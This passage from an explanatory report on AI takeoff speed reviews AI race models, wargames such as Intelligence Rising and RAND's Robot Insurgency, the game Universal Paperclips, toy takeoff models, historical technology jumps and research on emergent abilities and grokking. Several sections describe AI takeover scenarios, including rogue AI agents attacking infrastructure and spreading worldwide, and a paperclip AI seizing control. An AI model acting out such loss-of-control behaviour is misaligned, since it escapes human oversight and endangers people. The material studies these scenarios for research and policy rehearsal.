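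Some of these results reverse when the numbers change. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The finding about information also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes that rule, so that a small lead improves a team's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. Public knowledge of capabilities is then more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead makes winning almost certain. Otherwise it reduces the danger on balance, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg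 and Koh in which secrecy is harmful because hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. It would therefore be unwise to advise AI companies to keep secrets because of the 2013 result.

The payoffs matter as much as the information. In the worked example, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, so the risk of disaster gives it no reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds a cost of uncontrolled superintelligence that can exceed the value of winning safely, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium. Its governments choose between pausing and racing, and the model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe teams also move faster, but in the main version only they bear the risk.

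All the danger in the 2013 model comes from subtracting a team's precautions, s, from c. If precautions helped a team finish sooner, so that the score were c + s, every team would choose complete safety, however many teams there were and however much they hated each other. Armstrong and colleagues say they assume that skimping on precautions makes disaster more likely, and they argue that this simple model is enough to give useful insights. It shows how teams that all want to avoid disaster can still make one likely. But nobody knows µ for real AI companies, so the model's percentages are not forecasts.

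### Intelligence Rising

In tabletop exercises, people make the decisions that race models represent with equations. Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics began developing in 2018, usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team can take two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects, secretly if it likes. A facilitator decides the results. AI advances through four levels, the last of which is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system usually has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

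*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The lessons come from three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the games. The players included students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

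Several patterns recurred:

- Companies almost always raced when research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves.
- Teams stole each other's research, and a theft late in the game could overturn everything that had gone before.
- In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it deploying radically transformative AI.
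- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when one did, somebody commonly broke it.
- No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

The game's rules partly explain these results. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and governments fell behind. Players found it easier to nationalise AI companies in China than in the United States, but the rules made American attempts pass extra checks. The rules also contributed to the broken agreements, because they let the facilitator secretly ask each party whether it wanted to cheat. The Chinese government seemed fairly responsible about safety, but most of the people playing it were from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable in that role.

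The teams' failure to delay deployment is more informative, because the rules allowed a delay and many players were already worried about AI risk. It is still weak evidence about real companies, because a disaster in the game hurt nobody and teams often reached radically transformative AI on the last turn, when waiting would have meant never deploying it. A version that continued for several turns afterwards would show how much the turn limit contributed to the rush to deploy.

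Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as mainly a teaching tool, but also useful for exploring plausible futures. They defend the small number of teams by arguing that few companies and governments control advanced AI. When early versions included other actors, these rarely affected the outcome. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected, to persuade players that it might be fast, and were surprised when the faster pace proved more accurate than their own estimates. This supports their choice of pace but not the dice rolls for safety. They acknowledge that the facilitators had similar backgrounds and influenced one another, and would like other teams to build their own games to compare results.

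### RAND's Robot Insurgency and the AI 2027 exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, begins its Robot Insurgency exercise after people have lost control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, describes four two-hour runs held over two months from that spring. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

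In the first turn, a cyberattack on robots, driverless cars, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The agents' motive is unknown.

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI system. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the response they would need in the second. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised. Many doubted the government could shut down selected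 robots and vehicles. Players in every run wanted a private channel to China set up in advance. In two runs they discussed what to ask of the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

These results can't show how likely such an attack is, because the script includes one. They also can't show whether officials would notice a loss of control in time, because the facilitator tells them about it. Smith and colleagues call the report an initial view and say that it's unclear how loss of control might come about. They plan to judge which policies are best only after many more runs. They argue that the exercise is useful because governments will probably make much of their AI policy in response to crises, and it helps to find out beforehand what officials would wish they had. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND's AGI centre has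 run hundreds of such simulations.

Another tabletop exercise accompanies *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress written as a story. A game master judges the effects of the players' moves, and a game can last six hours or more. A teaching walkthrough of *AI 2027* reports that the story drew on roughly 25 of these exercises and on comments from over 100 people. It also says that the writers call the story a "best guess" and don't recommend either of its two endings. Because the exercises helped shape the story, a game that ends in a similar way isn't independent confirmation of it.

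The exercise also works with other starting scenarios. For the *AGI × Animals Wargame*, organisers ran it once unchanged and then wrote a new scenario about animal welfare. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played a version in Warsaw, taking the parts of governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners and others. *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside. The game was a useful rehearsal for campaigners of how easily events could overwhelm their usual tactics, but it did not measure how often this would happen, since a calmer starting scenario might have left them more room.

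### Upgrades at fixed scores

Universal Paperclips (2017) is a browser game by Frank Lantz in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. It begins in a small factory and ends "somewhere after the fall of humanity" (GamesBeat, *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*).

In the game Universal Paperclips, new abilities unlock at fixed scores. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, the system first gains "trust", which it can spend on processors and memory, when it has made 2,000 paperclips. It gains more at 3,000, and then at 5,000, 8,000, 13,000 and so on, each milestone being the sum of the previous two. Later milestones are each about 1.6 times the one before, so if the number of paperclips grows exponentially, trust from milestones rises at a nearly constant rate.

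The takeover, however, is abrupt. Once the system has 70,000 operations, the game's unit of computation, the player can release the HypnoDrones, which bring the world under the system's control. Players who spend too much trust on processors and too little on memory can fall short of that number, and making enough paperclips to earn the missing trust is very slow. A later upgrade, described in the Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Drone Flocking*, becomes available at 50,000 drones and makes each drone added to the flock multiply every drone's output by ten.

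If Lantz had set the HypnoDrones at 700,000 operations, the takeover would have come later, and many players might never have reached it. Without the HypnoDrones, the system would have remained a very successful paperclip company. If each extra operation had instead given the system slightly more influence over people, they would have lost control gradually, with no threshold. The rest of the game would fit any of these three designs equally well, because only Lantz's choice determines what 70,000 operations can do.

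Lantz values the game because it absorbs players in an arbitrary goal and lets them experience exponential growth directly instead of reading about it. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, published by Rhizome, describes the game as unsettling but a takeover by a single AI system as seemingly remote, and asks why such a capable system would still misunderstand what its makers wanted. The game's rules don't address that question, since the score counts paperclips regardless of what the makers intended.

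### Search over an artificial landscape

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by niplav, produces jumps in capability through a search instead of a list of upgrades. Each point on an artificial landscape represents an algorithm, and its height represents how good that algorithm is at searching for better ones. At every step the system gains 0.1% more resources, searches the area around its current point and moves to the highest point it finds. A more intelligent system searches a larger area.

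niplav generated 14 landscapes, using a method designed for drawing mountains, and ran the model once on each. Nine runs had jumps after the first step. In one run, the system's intelligence went from 11 to 79, 174 and 247 in successive steps, and then grew by only 0.1% a step because it could find nothing higher nearby. In another, a single jump multiplied intelligence by about 16.

The size of that jump in years depends on how much time a step represents. A sixteenfold jump is four doublings. If the 0.1% growth represents Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, the jump equals six years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off for a discontinuity. If it represents world output, with a doubling every 20 years, the jump equals 80 years of progress. niplav mentions both possibilities and doesn't choose between them.

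The landscape also largely determines whether there is a jump. Suppose a system with an intelligence of 10 stands on a hill and can search 10 units in each direction. The next higher hill is 12 units away and 100 units high. Resources grow slowly for about 180 steps until the search reaches 12 units, and then the system's intelligence jumps from 12 to 120. If the landscape is instead an even slope that rises one unit for every unit of distance, the same search can double the system's height at each step, which produces a fast takeoff with no discontinuity.

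niplav considers the model highly inadequate as a picture of real AI. Real algorithms probably differ far more than the heights on these landscapes, with most of them useless and a very few extremely good. A reader objected that even a perfect algorithm is limited by the information it receives, since a camera image may not contain enough detail to identify a face. niplav also suggests that people who had controlled a system before a jump might be unable to control it afterwards, but there are no people in the model. The defence is that sceptics can point to the exact assumption they reject, change the code and find out when the jumps disappear.

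### Rehearsing decisions and estimating odds

The games represent the threshold, the pace and the loss of control in quite different ways:

| Game | Threshold | Pace | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race model of Armstrong and colleagues | The finish line | None, as the model has no clock | A random draw, with odds set by the winner's safety level |
| Intelligence Rising | The fourth level of AI | Two years a turn, with progress set by the designers | Usually a dice roll |
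| Robot Insurgency | Already crossed | One week between turns | Scripted |
| Universal Paperclips | 70,000 operations | Depends on the player's output | Certain once the player releases the drones |
| niplav's model | Higher ground coming within reach | Depends on the landscape | Absent |

None of these games can estimate how likely a takeover is. If a facilitator rules that a new AI system is safe only on a roll of five or six, about two-thirds of the systems that players deploy will be unsafe, and playing another thousand games would only measure the odds set by that rule more precisely. Similarly, niplav's nine runs out of 14 measure how often jumps occur on landscapes made by one method. The Leela chess project could test its odds games against strong human players under the same rules, but nobody has a set of real AI takeovers with which to check the rules of the takeover games.

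They are more useful for rehearsing decisions. Officials in RAND's exercise found that two sensible responses conflicted, which would be worth knowing even if an attack like the scripted one were very unlikely. A rehearsal can still teach the wrong lesson if the script leaves out the hard part. That may happen when a facilitator announces that the AI agents are out of control, because participants then don't have to work it out themselves.

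The games can also expose assumptions, particularly when someone changes only one rule. Later researchers did this with the race models and found that the danger of sharing information depends on how decisive a small lead is. Tabletop exercises rarely do this, because each game is slow and the players differ every time. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a way to trace the cyberattack quickly. If those players still couldn't agree on a response, faster attribution would look less valuable than the players in the first four runs believed.

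## How often technologies have jumped in the past

Long records of technologies such as ships, bridges and explosives show how often progress has jumped, but no such record exists for AI takeovers. The main study of the technology records is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020. It covers 38 trends and looks for discontinuities, meaning single steps worth at least ten years of earlier progress.

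### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs and, according to the magazine Discover, offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. They then looked for measures with usable data, such as how many pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day. At the end of 2019 they still had around fifty suggestions to start or finish investigating.

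The researchers measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it. A researcher judged this case by case.

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained one of at least a hundred. In 12 trends, or 32%, there was a jump that was both robust and at least a hundred years long. Ten events caused all of these:

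| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
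| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

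### Nuclear weapons, by weight and by cost

The figure for nuclear weapons comes from comparing explosives with the same weight of TNT:

1. Around the year 800, gunpowder released about half as much energy as TNT. By 1942 the best explosive released 1.85 times as much as TNT.
2. That is a 3.7-fold rise in 1,142 years, or one doubling every 605 years.
3. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. This was some 2,400 times the 1942 record, or about 11.25 doublings.
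4. At 605 years each, those doublings would have taken about 6,800 years. They took three.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to seven thousand years. If earlier progress had been linear instead of exponential, the same jump would equal almost four million years of progress. The exact number therefore means little, but there is a jump under any plausible reading of the earlier trend.

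Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including a share of the development costs, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. This comparison slightly favors TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Nuclear explosive power did eventually become cheap, at roughly $400 a ton under a 2013 American plan for new warheads, but AI Impacts has no price series showing how quickly this happened.

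*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) suggests two reasons why the first bombs were so powerful for their weight. The first is that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The weakest nuclear source in its table of fuels and explosives holds over a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the richest chemical one. That alone didn't guarantee a jump. Jet cars were also capable of much higher speeds than piston-engined ones, but the first jet cars to beat them were only slightly faster. The second reason is that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers couldn't start with a weak nuclear bomb and gradually improve it. A commenter objected that the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon equivalent to only about ten tons of TNT, but another replied that it was closer to other nuclear weapons in explosive power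 per kilogram. AI has been different so far, because weak language models worked well enough for developers to build, sell and improve them.

### Penicillin and syphilis

Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis but did not cause a sudden drop in deaths. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds that the sharpest fall in the American death rate came around 1940 and equalled five years of progress at the earlier rate. Doctors first gave a patient penicillin in 1941, and in June 1942 the United States had made only enough to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the largest single drop equalled only four years of earlier progress, and the data begin just three years before that drop.

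Penicillin didn't clearly cure a larger share of the people who completed treatment, either. The older treatment, arsenic and bismuth, cured over 90% of them, compared with about 85% for penicillin in early results. But the older treatment took around a year and could be toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish the course. The number of patients who completed a cure might therefore have jumped, but AI Impacts found no figures good enough to graph it. Before arsenic and bismuth, doctors used mercury, which poisoned many patients and may not have worked, so progress was already fast when penicillin arrived.

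### What the jumps had in common

Several jumps happened when a technology that had been improving steadily crossed a threshold on some other measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of aeroplanes. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the transatlantic record all at once.

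Missiles had even less room to start gradually. An unpowered missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest earlier crossing averaged 288 knots. Grace points out that anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. AI could have a similar threshold where a system becomes able to do a whole job without help.

Jumps were also much more common in features that were not a technology's main purpose. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of some product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a jump of a hundred years. Size and altitude can jump when someone is willing to sacrifice other qualities for them. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years and never filled its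 holds. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive.

In 14 of the 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The method may explain part of the pattern, because the researchers generally waited for two jumps in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend. A sudden acceleration could therefore be counted as a jump even if no single step stood out.

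### How the choice of trend and measure affects the count

The researchers chose trends they suspected of jumping, so the 32% is not an estimate for technology in general. In a 2021 update of the study, AI Impacts (2015) describes the results as a loose upper bound. Some trends covered only short periods, though, so the study may have missed jumps outside them, which would have lowered the figure.

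The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of trend. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was far faster than a ship for a short message, but a ship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. If the measure is the time to send a 2,000-word letter, the telegraph's jump of over two thousand years becomes no progress. The size of the Great Eastern's jump depends on the trend. Royal Navy ships had been growing along an accelerating curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Extrapolating that curve instead of an exponential shrinks the jump from about 400 years to between 11 and 13.

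People still argue about whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump. *observed patterns around major technological advancements* says it is a mistake to attribute their sudden arrival entirely to physics, because scaling up uranium and plutonium production was also part of the progress. A commenter replied that anyone can make a historical jump disappear by picking a convenient measure and period. Production took years to build up, but the energy per kilogram still jumped. Which matters more depends on whether one wants to know how much warning there was or how different the new weapon was.

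### Chess and Go programs

The study includes two trends in AI, image recognition and chess, and neither had a jump of ten years. In image recognition, the neural network AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend in 2012, though the trend had only two years of data. In chess, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the highest rating on the association's list rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, apart from a four-year jump in 2008. That year the association introduced faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists that had kept the same computers also jumped at about that time, so better software explains part of the change.

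Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) used the steady rise in chess ratings to argue that exponential gains in computers and algorithms can produce slower gains in performance. Some readers objected, much as Ord does, that a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in playing strength. Under either interpretation, extending the trend shows that the 2008 jump was equal to four years of progress.

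*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* separates the effects of better software and faster hardware on chess ratings. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. But Stockfish 8, a much later program, had a rating of about 3,000 on a computer no faster than a home machine from that year, compared with 3,400 under modern tournament conditions. Home computers were therefore already fast enough for superhuman chess in 1997, and a single much better program could have made ratings jump. Programmers instead found the improvements gradually over many years, which is some evidence that spare computing power doesn't necessarily lead to a jump.

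Whether Go saw a jump is more disputed. Programs took almost half a century to go from a first attempt in 1968 to beating the top-ranked player in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Much of the gain came near the end. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games against the other leading programs. By the Elo formula, that record implies a lead of about 1,080 points, though an estimate that depends on a single loss is very rough. Some observers put AlphaGo at least a decade ahead of the trend.

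AlphaGo also had far more computing power than earlier programs. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for a match in October 2015. More hardware alone could raise AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. Other programs were improving quickly too, as their developers added neural networks. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, only about a year too early.

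The single-machine games show that the huge cluster can't explain all of AlphaGo's lead, but without a comparison on equal computers, nobody knows how much of it came from better ideas. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes AI Impacts requesting research on Go ratings adjusted for hardware, which it called a particularly important case. Go is not among the 38 trends. Adjusted ratings would show whether the software had jumped, but unadjusted ratings matter more for judging how suddenly a machine could overtake people. A company that abruptly spends much more on computers can produce a jump in ability even if its ideas improve smoothly.

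### A base rate for AI

In the study, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a robust jump of at least a century's progress, or 2% over twenty years. But such jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in an average trend, so if AI's passage from below human level to far above it were a typical stretch of progress, it would have roughly a 14% chance of happening in a jump. The 14% figure is probably the better base rate to start from, because AI may make a great deal of progress in a few years. Both figures are too high for technology in general because of how the trends were chosen.

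Neither figure covers the smaller jumps that would matter most in AI. At the recent pace of a doubling every 131 days, ten years of progress would multiply METR's time horizon by about 240 million. The study would not have counted a jump of only two years' progress, but such a jump would multiply the time horizon nearly fiftyfold, which could be enough to leave a company's safeguards inadequate.

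Christiano argues that progress should be smooth wherever many people are competing to improve something valuable. Large jumps in how well products do their main job were rare, which fits his argument, although six trends is a small sample. The cost of the first nuclear weapons fits too, because an enormous budget bought a jump in power without an obvious gain in value for money. On this view, most of the jumps in the study are poor precedents for AI, since companies are working very hard to improve it.

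Yudkowsky's side can accept that most graphs are smooth and still expect sudden consequences. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that a steady line often continues for another year or two. It is hard to know which level on the line corresponds to an important change in the world. Chess ratings did not jump in 1997, though a machine first beat the world champion in a match that year. Cost per ton of explosive power is similarly a poor guide to what changed in 1945, when a single aircraft became able to destroy a city with one bomb.

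Estimates of how often technologies jump have moved in both directions. AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate extremely low, after verifying only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020 it had found many more, and Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. A later informal survey classed 12 of 50 technologies as having made a big jump. Its author supposed that a third of those would prove large and robust on closer study, which would make the rate 8%, a quarter of the 32% in the original study. Grace listed studying a more random sample of trends as future work.

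## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly in trained models

Language models provide more direct evidence about AI than ships or explosives do. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In the early 2020s, researchers reported many emergent abilities, which seemed to appear only in models above a certain size. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes whether these abilities appear suddenly as contested.

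### Which abilities seemed to jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near the level of random guessing, then rises steeply at some size. Eight of their main examples used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples, then answers a new question with no extra training. The table gives five cases, from OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM.

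| Ability | Model | Parameters | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better at maths problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully when a question invites a common falsehood | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
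| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 failed the last of these tests at every size, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. PaLM later passed with the same basic design and more computation, so the failure of every existing model is weak evidence that the next one will fail. It is hard to say how sudden PaLM's success was, because Google trained no PaLM model between the 62-billion-parameter version, which failed, and the 540-billion-parameter version, which passed using about ten times as much computation. AI Impacts' method of measuring jumps in years doesn't help, because the score had never risen before and there was no earlier rate of progress to compare with.

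The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to chance, while PaLM did better with 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data. Training models to follow instructions seemed at first to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers later made it work with 11 billion.

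Wei and colleagues also noticed that a test can hide progress if it gives no credit for nearly correct answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answers rose with model size, even though their test scores stayed flat. The researchers considered scoring at best an incomplete explanation for emergence, because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice questions, where a model can't lose marks by getting one part of a long answer wrong.

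### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method explains many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰.

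| Chance of getting each symbol right | Average number of wrong symbols | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As accuracy per symbol rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.99, the chance of getting a ten-symbol answer perfectly right rises from about 11% to about 90%. A small test can also hide partial ability. A model that gets half the symbols right produces a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. These calculations assume that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real answers, but they give curves much like the published ones. As with Elo ratings, the choice of scale affects what looks sudden. Between 0.80 and 0.99 accuracy, the error rate per symbol falls twentyfold, which is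 a large change when measured as a ratio.

Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump in another way. A model that gives the right option a probability of 26% and a wrong one 28% gets no marks, while a slightly better model that reverses those figures gets full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a hidden score rises smoothly but the test result jumps because it records only whether that score has passed a fixed level. A claim that an ability is emergent is stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and sets of questions, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind the ability.

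Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They first gave GPT-3 models of different sizes two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Ability at the longer sums seemed to appear suddenly when they gave marks only for perfect answers, but it improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes got the whole answer right.

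"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that at most five of the 39 BIG-Bench metrics showed emergence. Two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics, since widely used metrics would probably account for the most cases anyway. A more direct test rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, and the sudden jumps in performance disappeared.

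Finally, they deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. Accuracy at recognising handwritten characters rose steadily with network size. But when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, the same kind of network seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

These tests show that the scoring method can create a jump, as it did in the best-known case, GPT-3's arithmetic. They don't show that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have real emergent abilities, and later experiments have found changes that remain sudden under smoother metrics.

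### Abilities that wait for a certain loss

Pre-training is a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Pre-training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%.

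For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were one multiple-choice exam and one set of maths word problems in each language, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, so loss predicted ability better than size did.

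The researchers repeated the two exams with smoother metrics. The probability that models assigned to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. If it picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100%, its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it gives each option 25%, its score is 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' test with LaMDA, because a smooth Brier score may partly reflect a model becoming less overconfident. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found emergence under a probability-based metric on two multiple-choice tests.

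The objection about metrics does not invalidate Du and colleagues' result, but the result is more a bend in the curve than a jump, because scores are flat when loss is above the threshold and climb gradually as it falls below. The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to their models and training text. A company using different text, or splitting it into tokens differently, would get different losses and have to find its own threshold. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses hope that future research will find reliable thresholds for abilities such as strategic planning.

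### Grokking

Some small networks memorise their training examples and only much later learn the rule behind them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) called this "grokking", a word for understanding something deeply. In their best-known example, a network with about 400,000 parameters learned division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock with 97 hours. The researchers trained it on half of the possible problems and tested it on the rest. It got nearly all the training problems right in under 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of solving new ones until 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to get almost all of them right.

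Grokking takes much longer when there are fewer training examples. On one task, when the training set contained about 25–30% of the possible examples, removing one percentage point increased the time the network took to solve examples it hadn't seen by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it take five to eight times as long.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network during the wait. They trained one on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 equals 7, using 30% of the possible sums. After training, they found that the network turned each number into an angle on a circle and added numbers by adding the angles. It used waves of only five frequencies to do this, so the researchers could go back to earlier versions of the network, remove those five, and see how much worse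 its answers became. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, and training had three phases:

1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training sums. It made no use of the five frequencies.
2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, removing the frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums. The network was gradually switching to the general method, but it still did badly on new sums.
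3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its performance on new sums suddenly became almost perfect.

The training procedure constantly pushed the network's weights towards zero. This pressure favoured the general method, which needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without any such pressure, the network didn't grok. The sudden change in test results therefore came at the end of a long, gradual change inside the network.

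This is encouraging for anyone who wants advance warning, but Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for only because they had studied the finished network, and they couldn't predict when the change would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers still usually build such measures from a finished model and then apply them to its earlier versions. Grokking also depends heavily on training conditions. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Large language models usually see far more text than they could memorise, so a long delay between memorising and generalising may be uncommon in them, though Du and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with particular patterns in the text.

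### Training runs that differ only by chance

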